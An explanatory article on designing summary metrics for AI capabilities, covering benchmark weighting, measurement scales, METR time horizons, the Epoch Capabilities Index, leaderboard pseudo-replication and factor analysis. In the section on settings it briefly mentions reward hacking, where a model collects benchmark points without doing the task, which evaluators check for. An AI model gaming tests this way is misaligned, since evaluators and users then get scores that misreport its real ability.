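# Choosing summary metrics for the capabilities of AI models

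## What a summary metric is, and why capabilities cannot simply be counted

A summary metric for AI models is one number, or a few, that summarises a model's performance over many tasks. Developers publish results on dozens of tests when they release a model, and outside organisations run many more, so people who buy, forecast or regulate these systems look for something shorter. The law already relies on such measurements. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with tools that include "indicators and benchmarks" (quoted in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

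Anyone who builds a summary metric has to decide which abilities to treat as separate, how much weight to give each, and which tests to run. These decisions can change which model scores highest.

### Benchmarks and the score table

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. An item might be a multiple-choice question or a bug to fix in a program. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. The results form a score table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is a small invented example.

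| | Coding | Maths | Vision | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 66 | 62 |

Real score tables are far larger and full of gaps, since nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The same base model can also score differently depending on how much reasoning it does before answering and whether it can use tools such as web search. Each row therefore stands for a model configuration, meaning one base model under one setting. If a table mixes settings, differences between rows can reflect the settings as well as the models.

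A benchmark becomes saturated when leading models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2024 leading models already scored around 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from chemistry to law. When two models score near the maximum, the few points between them may be due as much to mistakes in the answer key as to differences between the models.

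Most methods for shortening a score table depend on correlation. Two benchmarks correlate when the models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. The usual coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. A correlation depends on which models are in the table. Adding a batch of specialised coding models may well lower the correlation between the coding and vision columns, even though the tests haven't changed.

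### Capability and performance

A score table records performance, which is what a model did on certain items under certain conditions. People want to know about capability, which is what the model can do across a range of tasks. Kearns notes that users care little about any particular maths benchmark but do care whether a system can do the mathematics in their tax return. Nobody observes a capability directly. Researchers infer it from success on tasks that supposedly require it, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. They need to state the range of inputs the inference covers, because a capability can be absent, partly present or robustly present.

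Cognitive scientists have long drawn this distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does with that knowledge). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies it to machines, using infants and chimpanzees as examples. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which looks like ignorance of gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim still failed to learn its syntax, which suggests a lack of competence. In both cases, researchers removed an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question and checked whether the failure persisted.

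Language models show the same gap. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models produced no "non-causal" solutions, an unusual type, in 300 ordinary responses. When the researchers asked for such solutions directly, the models produced them in 75 of 90 attempts. The researchers decided to add these requests only after the main study, so the exact rate deserves little weight, but 75 successes would be unlikely if the models lacked the capability.

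Scores can also overstate capability. Kearns lists several ways this can happen. The best known is contamination, in which benchmark items leak into the training data and the model reproduces memorised answers. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem or paraphrasing a question can shift a score drastically. Averaging scores into a summary metric does not remove these problems, because the average still measures performance, and inferring capability from it requires a further argument.

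### Why the number of capabilities is not a fact about models

Capabilities cannot be counted like a spider's legs, which number eight no matter who counts them, or added like two lengths, which make a third when laid end to end. Perrier (2025) observes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that the attributes people want to measure in AI systems are at best partly overlapping or ill-defined, and that there is little theoretical basis for combining or even ordering them.

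One difficulty is that benchmark scores have no fixed unit. A score of 80% means 80% of a particular set of items, and the same model could score 40% on a harder set. The scores also don't support all the arithmetic that people do with them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the standard distinction between ratio scales and interval scales. Ratio scales, such as length in metres, have a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense. On interval scales, such as degrees Celsius, only differences are meaningful. A percentage correct is not guaranteed to measure capability on either kind of scale. Twice the score need not mean twice the ability, and gaining ten points near the top of a benchmark may take more improvement than gaining ten in the middle. The paper instead rates the demands of each item on a scale where zero means no demand.

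The lack of a natural unit does not in itself rule out measurement. Romero and colleagues point out that physical units also began as agreements. The metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and James Watt's horsepower let people compare quite different sources of power. AI evaluation has no comparable agreement yet. The hours a skilled person needs for a task are perhaps the closest candidate, but Romero and colleagues doubt that hours can serve as a common unit across diverse cognitive tasks.

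Capabilities are also hard to count because they overlap. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* that when a model fails a reasoning problem, the fault may lie in its reasoning, its memory for the premises or its attention to the relevant one. Their taxonomy of language-model capabilities has 14 domains, which they say do not divide cognition into mutually exclusive parts. When they sorted 15,934 research papers by the domains studied, 1,864 fell under both reasoning and language-semantic competence (roughly, grasp of meaning).

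The same taxonomy also contains 91 subskills, so the same language model can be described as having 14 capabilities or 91, depending on how finely someone wants to describe tasks. The choice is harmless within the taxonomy, but it affects any metric that averages across capabilities.

Go back to models A and B. On three tests B leads, 62 to 60. Now replace the coding test by three near-copies of it, on each of which both models score exactly as they did on the original. There are five tests in the table, and the means become:

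- Model A: (80 + 80 + 80 + 60 + 40) / 5 = 68
- Model B: (60 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 66) / 5 = 61.2

A now leads by almost seven points, though neither model has changed. The copies have raised the weight of coding from a third of the total to three fifths. With *k* versions of the coding test, A's lead is (20*k* − 26) / (*k* + 2), so a single extra copy reverses the order. Splitting the vision test into three instead gives B 63.6 and A 52.

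MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use these counts to make the point that a simple average over questions favours models that are good at law. The average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, although nobody decided that law matters that much more. On those two subjects alone, a model that is ten percentage points better at law and fifty points worse at chemistry would still score higher.

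One fix is to average within each domain first and then across domains, which restores the 60 and 62 in the example. But this requires already knowing that the three coding tests belong together and that vision is one domain rather than four, which the counting was supposed to determine.

### Two ways to read a summary

Whether the move from 60 to 68 is a mistake depends on what the number is for. Measurement theory distinguishes between reflective and formative models. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes both for indices of national wellbeing, and Sühr and colleagues do the same for AI tests.

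In a reflective model an underlying ability η causes the scores. Each score xᵢ depends on it with some strength λᵢ, called the loading, plus an error εᵢ:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

The summary is an estimate of the ability η. The tests are interchangeable signs of that ability, as readings from several thermometers are signs of one fever, so removing a test should leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

In a formative model the arrow runs the other way. The chosen parts define the quantity, each with a weight γᵢ, and ζ covers whatever the parts leave out:

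η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues treat national wellbeing this way. Health, income and clean air make it up, so an index without health would measure something else. They call this a conceptual choice that doesn't depend on whether the parts correlate or on the formula that combines them. A plain average can therefore fit either reading, and nobody can tell from the arithmetic which one its maker intended.

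Error means something different on each reading. On the reflective reading, it is the gap between the estimate and the true ability. Some of it comes from the peculiarities of an item, such as confusing wording, and some from the circumstances of the test. Kearns explains that using many tests helps because they share a signal about the ability, while their separate errors tend to cancel. Three near-copies also share their peculiarities, so these do not cancel, and the jump to 68 is wrong because A's ability did not change. A worse error is to estimate something that does not exist. Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition of validity: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together may meet this definition for "general ability", or they may mostly reflect how much computation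 went into training each model.

On the formative reading, there is no hidden quantity for the summary to measure, so the three copies turn it into a different index, in which coding counts for 60%. A software company might want that index. An index can still be wrong if it lacks a part that its stated purpose requires, if it has a weight that nobody chose, or if the test for one of its parts measures that part badly. Dropping vision from the original table gives 70 for A and 60 for B. Those figures are an index of coding and maths, and they don't measure a model's fitness for work with images.

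In practice people switch from one reading to the other. They average whatever tests are available, then describe the result as if it were an estimate of a single trait. Sühr and colleagues document this switch in published wording. The paper introducing MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", although the people who built those three had not claimed this.

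### Shared and specific measures

A short summary of benchmark scores is possible only if some benchmarks rise and fall together, and a single number is enough if all of them do. Kearns describes the mix of strong and weak correlations that an evaluator hopes to find, using two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, as an example. The two should correlate with each other, or it is hard to believe that both measure mathematics. They should also correlate more with each other than either does with a geography quiz, since otherwise there is no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from being good at benchmarks in general.

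A shared measure summarises what many benchmarks have in common. A specific measure summarises one domain, or what remains in that domain after the shared measure is taken out. In the invented table, the mean is a crude shared measure, and each domain's difference from the mean is a crude specific measure. Model A has a mean of 60, with differences of +20 in coding, 0 in maths and −20 in vision. Model B has a mean of 62, with differences of −2, −2 and +4. Because the means are nearly equal, a buyer who sees only the means would miss most of what distinguishes the two models.

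The summaries in use fall into a few families:

- An average adds up scores, with equal or chosen weights, and divides by the total weight.
- A fitted index places models and benchmarks on one scale and predicts each score from the distance between them, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).
- A domain profile keeps several numbers apart; Romero and colleagues use 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge.
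- A time horizon gives the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate.
- Pretraining loss records how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, and needs no benchmark at all.

### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that the shared measure of models should be generality, meaning how broadly and reliably they perform, rather than intelligence. They point out that psychology and neuroscience have no settled definition of intelligence, and that tests meant to capture it predict other results poorly. In their comparison, a model that scores higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles does not necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preferences between answers, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text.

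Their argument separates three commitments that usually travel together. Generality is the aim of doing well over a wide range of tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks will always represent that range. Realism is the belief that one real property, intelligence, produces the success. Write f(t) for a model's success rate on task t and q(t) for the probability that the task comes up. Generality is then expected success:

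G = Σ q(t) f(t)

Stability replaces the open range of tasks with a fixed subset. Realism adds that every f(t) derives from a hidden quantity inside the model. G would be the same whether or not this were true, so Dhar and colleagues think evaluators don't need to assume realism. One objection is that people who do well at one thing often do well at others. Dhar and colleagues reply that overlapping demands between tasks can produce such correlations without a common trait.

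They also illustrate the point with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds no quantity that fits all three sports. Only the third, who works across the whole range of sports, succeeds. This is a weak argument against realism, because whether one hidden quantity can account for many tasks is an empirical question and the story stipulates the answer.

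The case for generality works better as advice about what to claim than as a way to avoid the choices described above. The probabilities q(t) are weights, and the three copies of the coding test raised q for coding from a third to three fifths. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", so someone still has to decide what the sample should represent. They also want success plotted against difficulty, because two models can have equal means even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They calculate that averaging over n tasks cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, but this assumes that the tasks are independent, and near-copies of a coding test are not.

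## Deciding what the summary must represent and collecting the scores

A company choosing a coding model and a regulator deciding which models need extra checks can start from the same score table, but they need different numbers from it. Anyone building a summary should therefore first name something outside the table that the summary has to agree with, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the summary is wrong.

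### Four uses of a summary

Choosing between current models is the simplest use. The summary must reflect how well each model would do the buyer's own work, at a price the buyer would pay. Only the order of the candidates matters, so an error can change the decision if it favours one candidate, but not if it inflates every score equally. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in its *Notas de investigación* (research notes) in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written bug fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. If that share is the same for every model, the ranking still holds. If one model is better at passing tests and another at writing code that people want, the benchmark may rank the wrong one higher. A domain profile or an average weighted by the buyer's workload suits this use.

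People who track progress over years have to compare models that never took the same tests. Their summary must show how much models have improved, not only which ones are better. An error in a single model's score matters little, because a trend through dozens of models averages it out. A scale on which each point comes to represent less capability over time does more damage, because steady progress then looks like faster progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, based partly on progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). "Twice the rate" makes sense on that index only if a point represents the same amount of capability in both periods.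 A fitted index or a time horizon suits this use, because either can put old and new models on one scale.

A forecaster wants to know how well a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried it on. The summary should therefore be tested against results that weren't used to build it, by measuring the gap between predicted and actual success. If the number predicts well, it hardly matters whether it can properly be called a capability. Forecasters would naturally start with a shared measure and add a specific one when the new tasks come from one domain. Pretraining loss is available even earlier, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Forecasters need to check their predictors, because sensible ones sometimes fail. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation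 between a job's price and models' success rate, although price should reflect the hours of work involved. Thomas Kwa, who describes this result in a note for METR (2026), still has no explanation for it.

A risk threshold turns the summary into a yes-or-no answer, which has to match whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing. The two possible mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that missing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Restricting a model then does less expected harm whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. The regulator therefore needs the uncertainty as well as the best estimate. A specific measure of the dangerous domain, taken at the model's strongest setting, suits this use better than a general average, since a model can be mediocre overall and dangerous in one domain. Kaplan discusses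 a proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss, but that measure doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour.

### The problem of units

Tracking progress requires equal units, which percentage-correct scores do not provide. On a test whose items are all equally hard, ability can be measured by the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by 0.41, while going from 85% to 95% raises them by 1.21, three times as much, though both gains are ten points. Real tests mix easy and hard items, which distorts the scale further. If most items are of middling difficulty and only a few are hard, a steadily improving model's score will rise quickly through the middle of the range and then appear to stall.

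Elo ratings, which come from chess, use log-odds directly. When model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the probability that A wins a comparison is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points means a 64% chance of winning, whether the two models are rated high or low. The units are equal, but they measure only the chance of winning. If A's answers are always very slightly better than B's, and the judges can tell, A wins every time and the gap in ratings grows without limit. The gap doesn't show whether A is slightly or vastly more useful, and the ratings don't show whether either model is any good.

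The ECI gets its units from a fitted curve that relates benchmark scores to capability. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, describes the scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The equal spacing depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched to fit each benchmark. A curve of another shape might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

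Time horizon is measured in hours, which form a ratio scale, but a model that completes tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as capable. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it has grown by as many hours in the latest seven months as in the whole previous history of computing. Few people would say the same of capability. Epoch notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, or a factor of 16.

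Some critics conclude that there is no good vertical axis for a graph of AI capability. Such a graph relies on two links, one from the scores to whatever the tests measure, and one from that to the ability people care about. Even if these links are loose, a model that scores higher on good maths tests is probably better at maths, but the links must be almost exact to preserve the size of the difference. To see why, let C be a model's index value and f any function that always rises. Then f(C) ranks the models as C does, but the rate of progress becomes f′(C) × dC/dt. Choosing a different f can turn acceleration into deceleration, and we can't tell from the ranking which f is right.

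The argument succeeds against statements such as "twice as capable", and it should make readers wary of any claim that progress on a single index has sped up. It does not affect rankings, and it has little force against claims stated in the unit measured. For example, the truth of "Models now complete software tasks that take people four times as long as a year ago" does not depend on what capability is, provided that time is measured soundly.

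### Time horizon and its limits

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced time horizon to express what AI systems can do in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
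2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Where it lacks a reliable time, it uses an estimate.
3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With t for the length of a task, h for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is:

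P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A hypothetical model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has a predicted success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. h and β determine every horizon, which is why METR warns that its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds, but that figure is not reliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

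A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire could do in two hours.

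The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The scarcity of long tasks widens the intervals for the strongest models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. An enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. METR later marked every horizon above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. Modelling choices matter more as fewer tasks remain hard for the models. When METR (2026) corrected one mistake in the fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

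The choice of domain makes a much larger difference. METR's follow-up work found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Automatic scoring also leaves out work that people have to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in a November 2026 update with longer and more open-ended tasks, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

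Kwa argues that the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. Task lengths in the original suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so a 25% error in the human times barely changes the doubling rate. This argument works well for tracking progress over years, but it does not help a buyer comparing two models whose horizons differ by 20%.

### Which benchmarks to admit

A score table for general use needs many benchmarks, and most come with little evidence about what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. From these, 29 experts chose the final set and recorded what each paper defined, sampled, scored and claimed. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence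 of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The first figure errs on the high side because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured what users want. It is also somewhat uncertain, since two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the results would be reassuring only if the reviewers had missed a great deal.

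Whoever builds the table often has to calculate missing error bars. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 70% on 200 items, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends more than six points either side of the score.

The review also suggests checking how a benchmark's items were chosen, whether they are new, and what answer format they require before admitting it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on it would not predict how models handle large numbers. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 42.6% reused data from existing ones, and two columns of scores built from the same data partly duplicate each other. About a fifth required structured output, such as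 JSON, and a model can lose marks for the format even when its answer is right. Once the scores are collected, the correlations that Kearns recommends can show whether scores on a new maths benchmark rise and fall with scores on the others.

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also includes some older ones, because a wide range of difficulty makes the index more precise. These older benchmarks are essential for a trend that reaches back several years, since older models have few scores on anything else. A buyer choosing among current models could leave them out, because every candidate would score near the top. Epoch excludes benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

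### Settings, sources and gaps

Besides reasoning effort and tools, the builder should record each row's spending limit and its scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The right setting depends on the use. A buyer wants the setting they would pay for, a regulator wants the strongest one, and someone plotting a trend wants the setting chosen by the same rule every year. METR chooses its scaffold on a small development set before running the main tasks, so that the scaffold isn't tuned to the test. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets the points without doing the task, and check whether the model had a large enough budget.

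Developers publish many of the scores, and they may leave out the bad ones. Reporting the best of several attempts also inflates a score. If a developer runs a benchmark five times, chance moves each result by about two points, and the developer reports the highest, the published score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. Independent scores can be too low if an outsider sets a model up badly. Where a model has both kinds of score, it is useful to keep both and record who ran each, because the typical gap between them shows how far to trust developers' scores that nobody else has repeated.

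A coverage floor excludes models with too few benchmark scores. Epoch requires scores on at least four benchmarks. Meeting that minimum doesn't ensure that the scores are informative, since four saturated benchmarks show only that a model is better than they can measure. A stricter floor might also require at least one benchmark on which the model scores neither very high nor very low. But raising the floor will leave mostly famous models.

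Even above the floor, some scores will be missing, and averaging only the available ones is unreliable because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, from 49% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, to 12% on the hardest problems in MATH. A model with these six scores would average 35%, but its average would rise to 40% if the MATH score were missing.

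The builder can drop incomplete rows or columns, or impute the missing scores, which means filling them in with estimates. The invented table of models A and B shows the risks. With complete scores, B leads by 62 to 60. Suppose that nobody had run A on the vision test, where it scores 40:

- Averaging the scores that exist gives A 70 and B 62.
- Dropping the vision column gives A 70 and B 60.
- Imputing from B, which scored 6 points higher on vision than on its other tests, gives A an estimated 76 on vision and a mean of 72.

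All three methods put the wrong model ahead, and imputation does worst. A large table would give a far better estimate of how hard the vision test is, but A would still get a typical vision score for a model with its other results, because those results show no sign of its weakness. Imputation relies on patterns shared across models, so it misses what is peculiar to one model. Imputed scores are therefore more defensible in a shared measure than in a specific one. If a developer left the score out because it was low, every method will overstate the model's ability.

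### Near-copies among the models and items

Many entries on open leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so a table with thousands of entries holds far fewer independent observations. Treating each entry as independent is an error that Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. It makes any statistic computed from the table look too precise, and it skews the correlations between benchmarks towards the patterns found in the largest model families.

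Their study measures how much this and other features of a leaderboard affect its scores. The data come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and cover 4,287 submissions up to March 2025, with about 88 million answers to individual items. The six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (knowledge), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), GPQA (graduate-level science), the hardest MATH problems, and IFEval (following instructions).

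In one part of the study, Hardy and colleagues split the variance of the scores by source. They treated each score as an overall mean plus separate effects for the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it and its deployment type, such as chat model or merged model. Interaction terms cover combinations, such as a contributor whose models do unusually well on one benchmark. They fitted this equation twice, adding the number of parameters (a measure of model size) the second time.

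| Source of variance | Share | Share with model size included |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Interactions of two sources | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Interactions of three sources | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| Everything else | 15.0% | 11.3% |

The benchmark share mostly reflects difficulty, which raises or lowers every model's score alike and so cannot change the ranking in a complete table. Of the remaining 57%, the contributor accounts for about 15%, twice as much as the architecture. The contributor variable combines the submitting account with whether the model is still available. It also picks up unrecorded differences in training data and methods, so it is not a measure of a person's skill. Its lead over architecture is less certain than the table suggests. In simpler versions of the equation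 without interactions, the contributor's share was between 13.8% and 15.8% and the architecture's was between 9.2% and 11.0%.

Hardy and colleagues also tested whether benchmark items meet the assumption behind leaderboard scores. Adding up answers makes sense if items are independent once a model's capabilities are taken into account, so that getting one right doesn't help predict the result on another. The researchers drew small random sets of items from each benchmark 400 times and fitted six statistical models of how the answers are related. These ranged from one with a separate ability for each benchmark to one with a single general factor, the statistical dimension behind most of the correlation. They preferred a bifactor model, in which every item depends on the general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. It predicted held-out answers as well as the model with separate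 abilities did, and fitted the correlations between items much better.

None of the six models removed the dependence between items, and all of them underestimated how strongly items on different benchmarks were related. Shuffling the items between benchmarks at random worsened the bifactor model's fit only slightly, so the benchmark labels explain little of the pattern that the general factor leaves unexplained. Near-duplicate questions could produce these leftover correlations, and so could a shared feature such as an answer format that some AI models mishandle. In either case, the test provides less information than its length suggests. A set of n items with an average leftover correlation of r provides about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent items. For 100 items and an r of 0.1, that is about nine.

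The last part of the study estimates each model's general factor, adjusting for contributor and deployment type, and compares the new ranking with the published one. The two rankings broadly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but they differ sharply at the top. Only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, though about 90% stayed in the top 10%. The general factor rose reliably with model size (0.97 on an index with a maximum of 1), while the relation between size and raw scores varied considerably across parts of the leaderboard (0.53 on a similar but not identical index). Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly grew with size, with the clear exception of MMLU-Pro's.

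The adjusted ranking measures something different from the published one, so the reshuffling does not prove that the published order was wrong. A buyer who wants the best model doesn't care whether its strength comes from its size or from a contributor's clever training. The bifactor model is also known to exaggerate the general factor in data on people, and its fit here fell short of the usual standard on some measures. The exact shares apply only to these six benchmarks and to a population of open models that ended in early 2025. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that a lead of a few places at the top of such a leaderboard is weak evidence of a better model.

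The simplest way to protect against pseudo-replication in a score table is to keep one model from each family or give each family the same total weight. Keeping all the models is reasonable if the analysis includes an effect for each family, as Hardy and colleagues do for contributors. Resampling the table to estimate uncertainty should then draw whole families, because drawing single models would again count models from the same family as independent evidence.

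## Computing a measure of what the tests share

Suppose a table gives the scores of many models on four benchmarks, two in coding and two in mathematics, with no scores missing. The correlations below are invented, but they follow a typical pattern. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, especially the other test in the same subject.

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 |
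|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Maths 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

A plain average of the four columns, which weights the tests equally, could serve as a measure of what they share. Statistical methods can instead set the weights from the data and estimate how much of the variation in the table a single number per model can reproduce. Some can also compare models that were given different tests.

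### Principal component analysis

Benchmarks have different averages and spreads, so the analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score z of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model. Principal component analysis forms a weighted sum of these scores:

t = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + v₄z₄, with v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + v₄² = 1

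The weights are the ones that make t vary as much as possible between models. Without the condition on their squares, anyone could raise the variance simply by making all the weights larger. The weights solve the equation

Rv = λv

where R is the table of correlations, v is the list of weights (an eigenvector) and λ is the variance of t (its eigenvalue). The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests.

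In the example, equal weights of 0.5 solve the equation. The first row of the table gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.5, which is 3.0 × 0.5, and the other rows give the same result. The eigenvalue is therefore 3.0. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4 and the first component accounts for 3.0 / 4 = 75% of it. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25%.

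| Component | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Third | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.2 | 5% |

The second component contrasts coding with maths. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both coding tests and one below on both maths tests scores 2 on this component. It scores 0 on the first component, as does a model that is average on every test. The last two components only contrast the two tests within each pair.

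Using principal components does not prevent near-copies of a test from increasing the weight on the skill they measure. If someone adds a third coding test with the same correlations, coding's share of the weights in the first component rises from 50% to 62%. That is slightly more than the 60% it would have in a plain average, because a test that correlates strongly with many others gets a larger weight.

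### Factor analysis

Some of the variance in the first component is not shared by all four tests. Principal component analysis starts from the full variance of every test, including whatever is peculiar to it, and factor analysis sets that part aside. With a single factor, the standardised score on test i is

zᵢ = λᵢg + uᵢ

where g is the general factor (scaled to a variance of 1), λᵢ is the test's loading and uᵢ is everything peculiar to the test. This is the reflective model of measurement, written for standardised scores. If the peculiarities are unrelated to g and to each other, tests i and j must correlate at λᵢλⱼ, and g accounts for a share λᵢ² of the variance of test i.

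The data can contradict this equation. In the example, the best single-factor solution gives every test a loading of about 0.82, which implies that every pair of tests correlates at 0.67. The real correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, so one factor is not enough. Adding a factor s for each subject repairs the fit:

zᵢ = λᵢg + γᵢs + uᵢ

Tests from different subjects share only g, so λ² = 0.6. Tests from the same subject also share s, so λ² + γ² = 0.8 and γ² = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 of each test's variance is specific to that test. This is the bifactor model that Hardy and colleagues preferred for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

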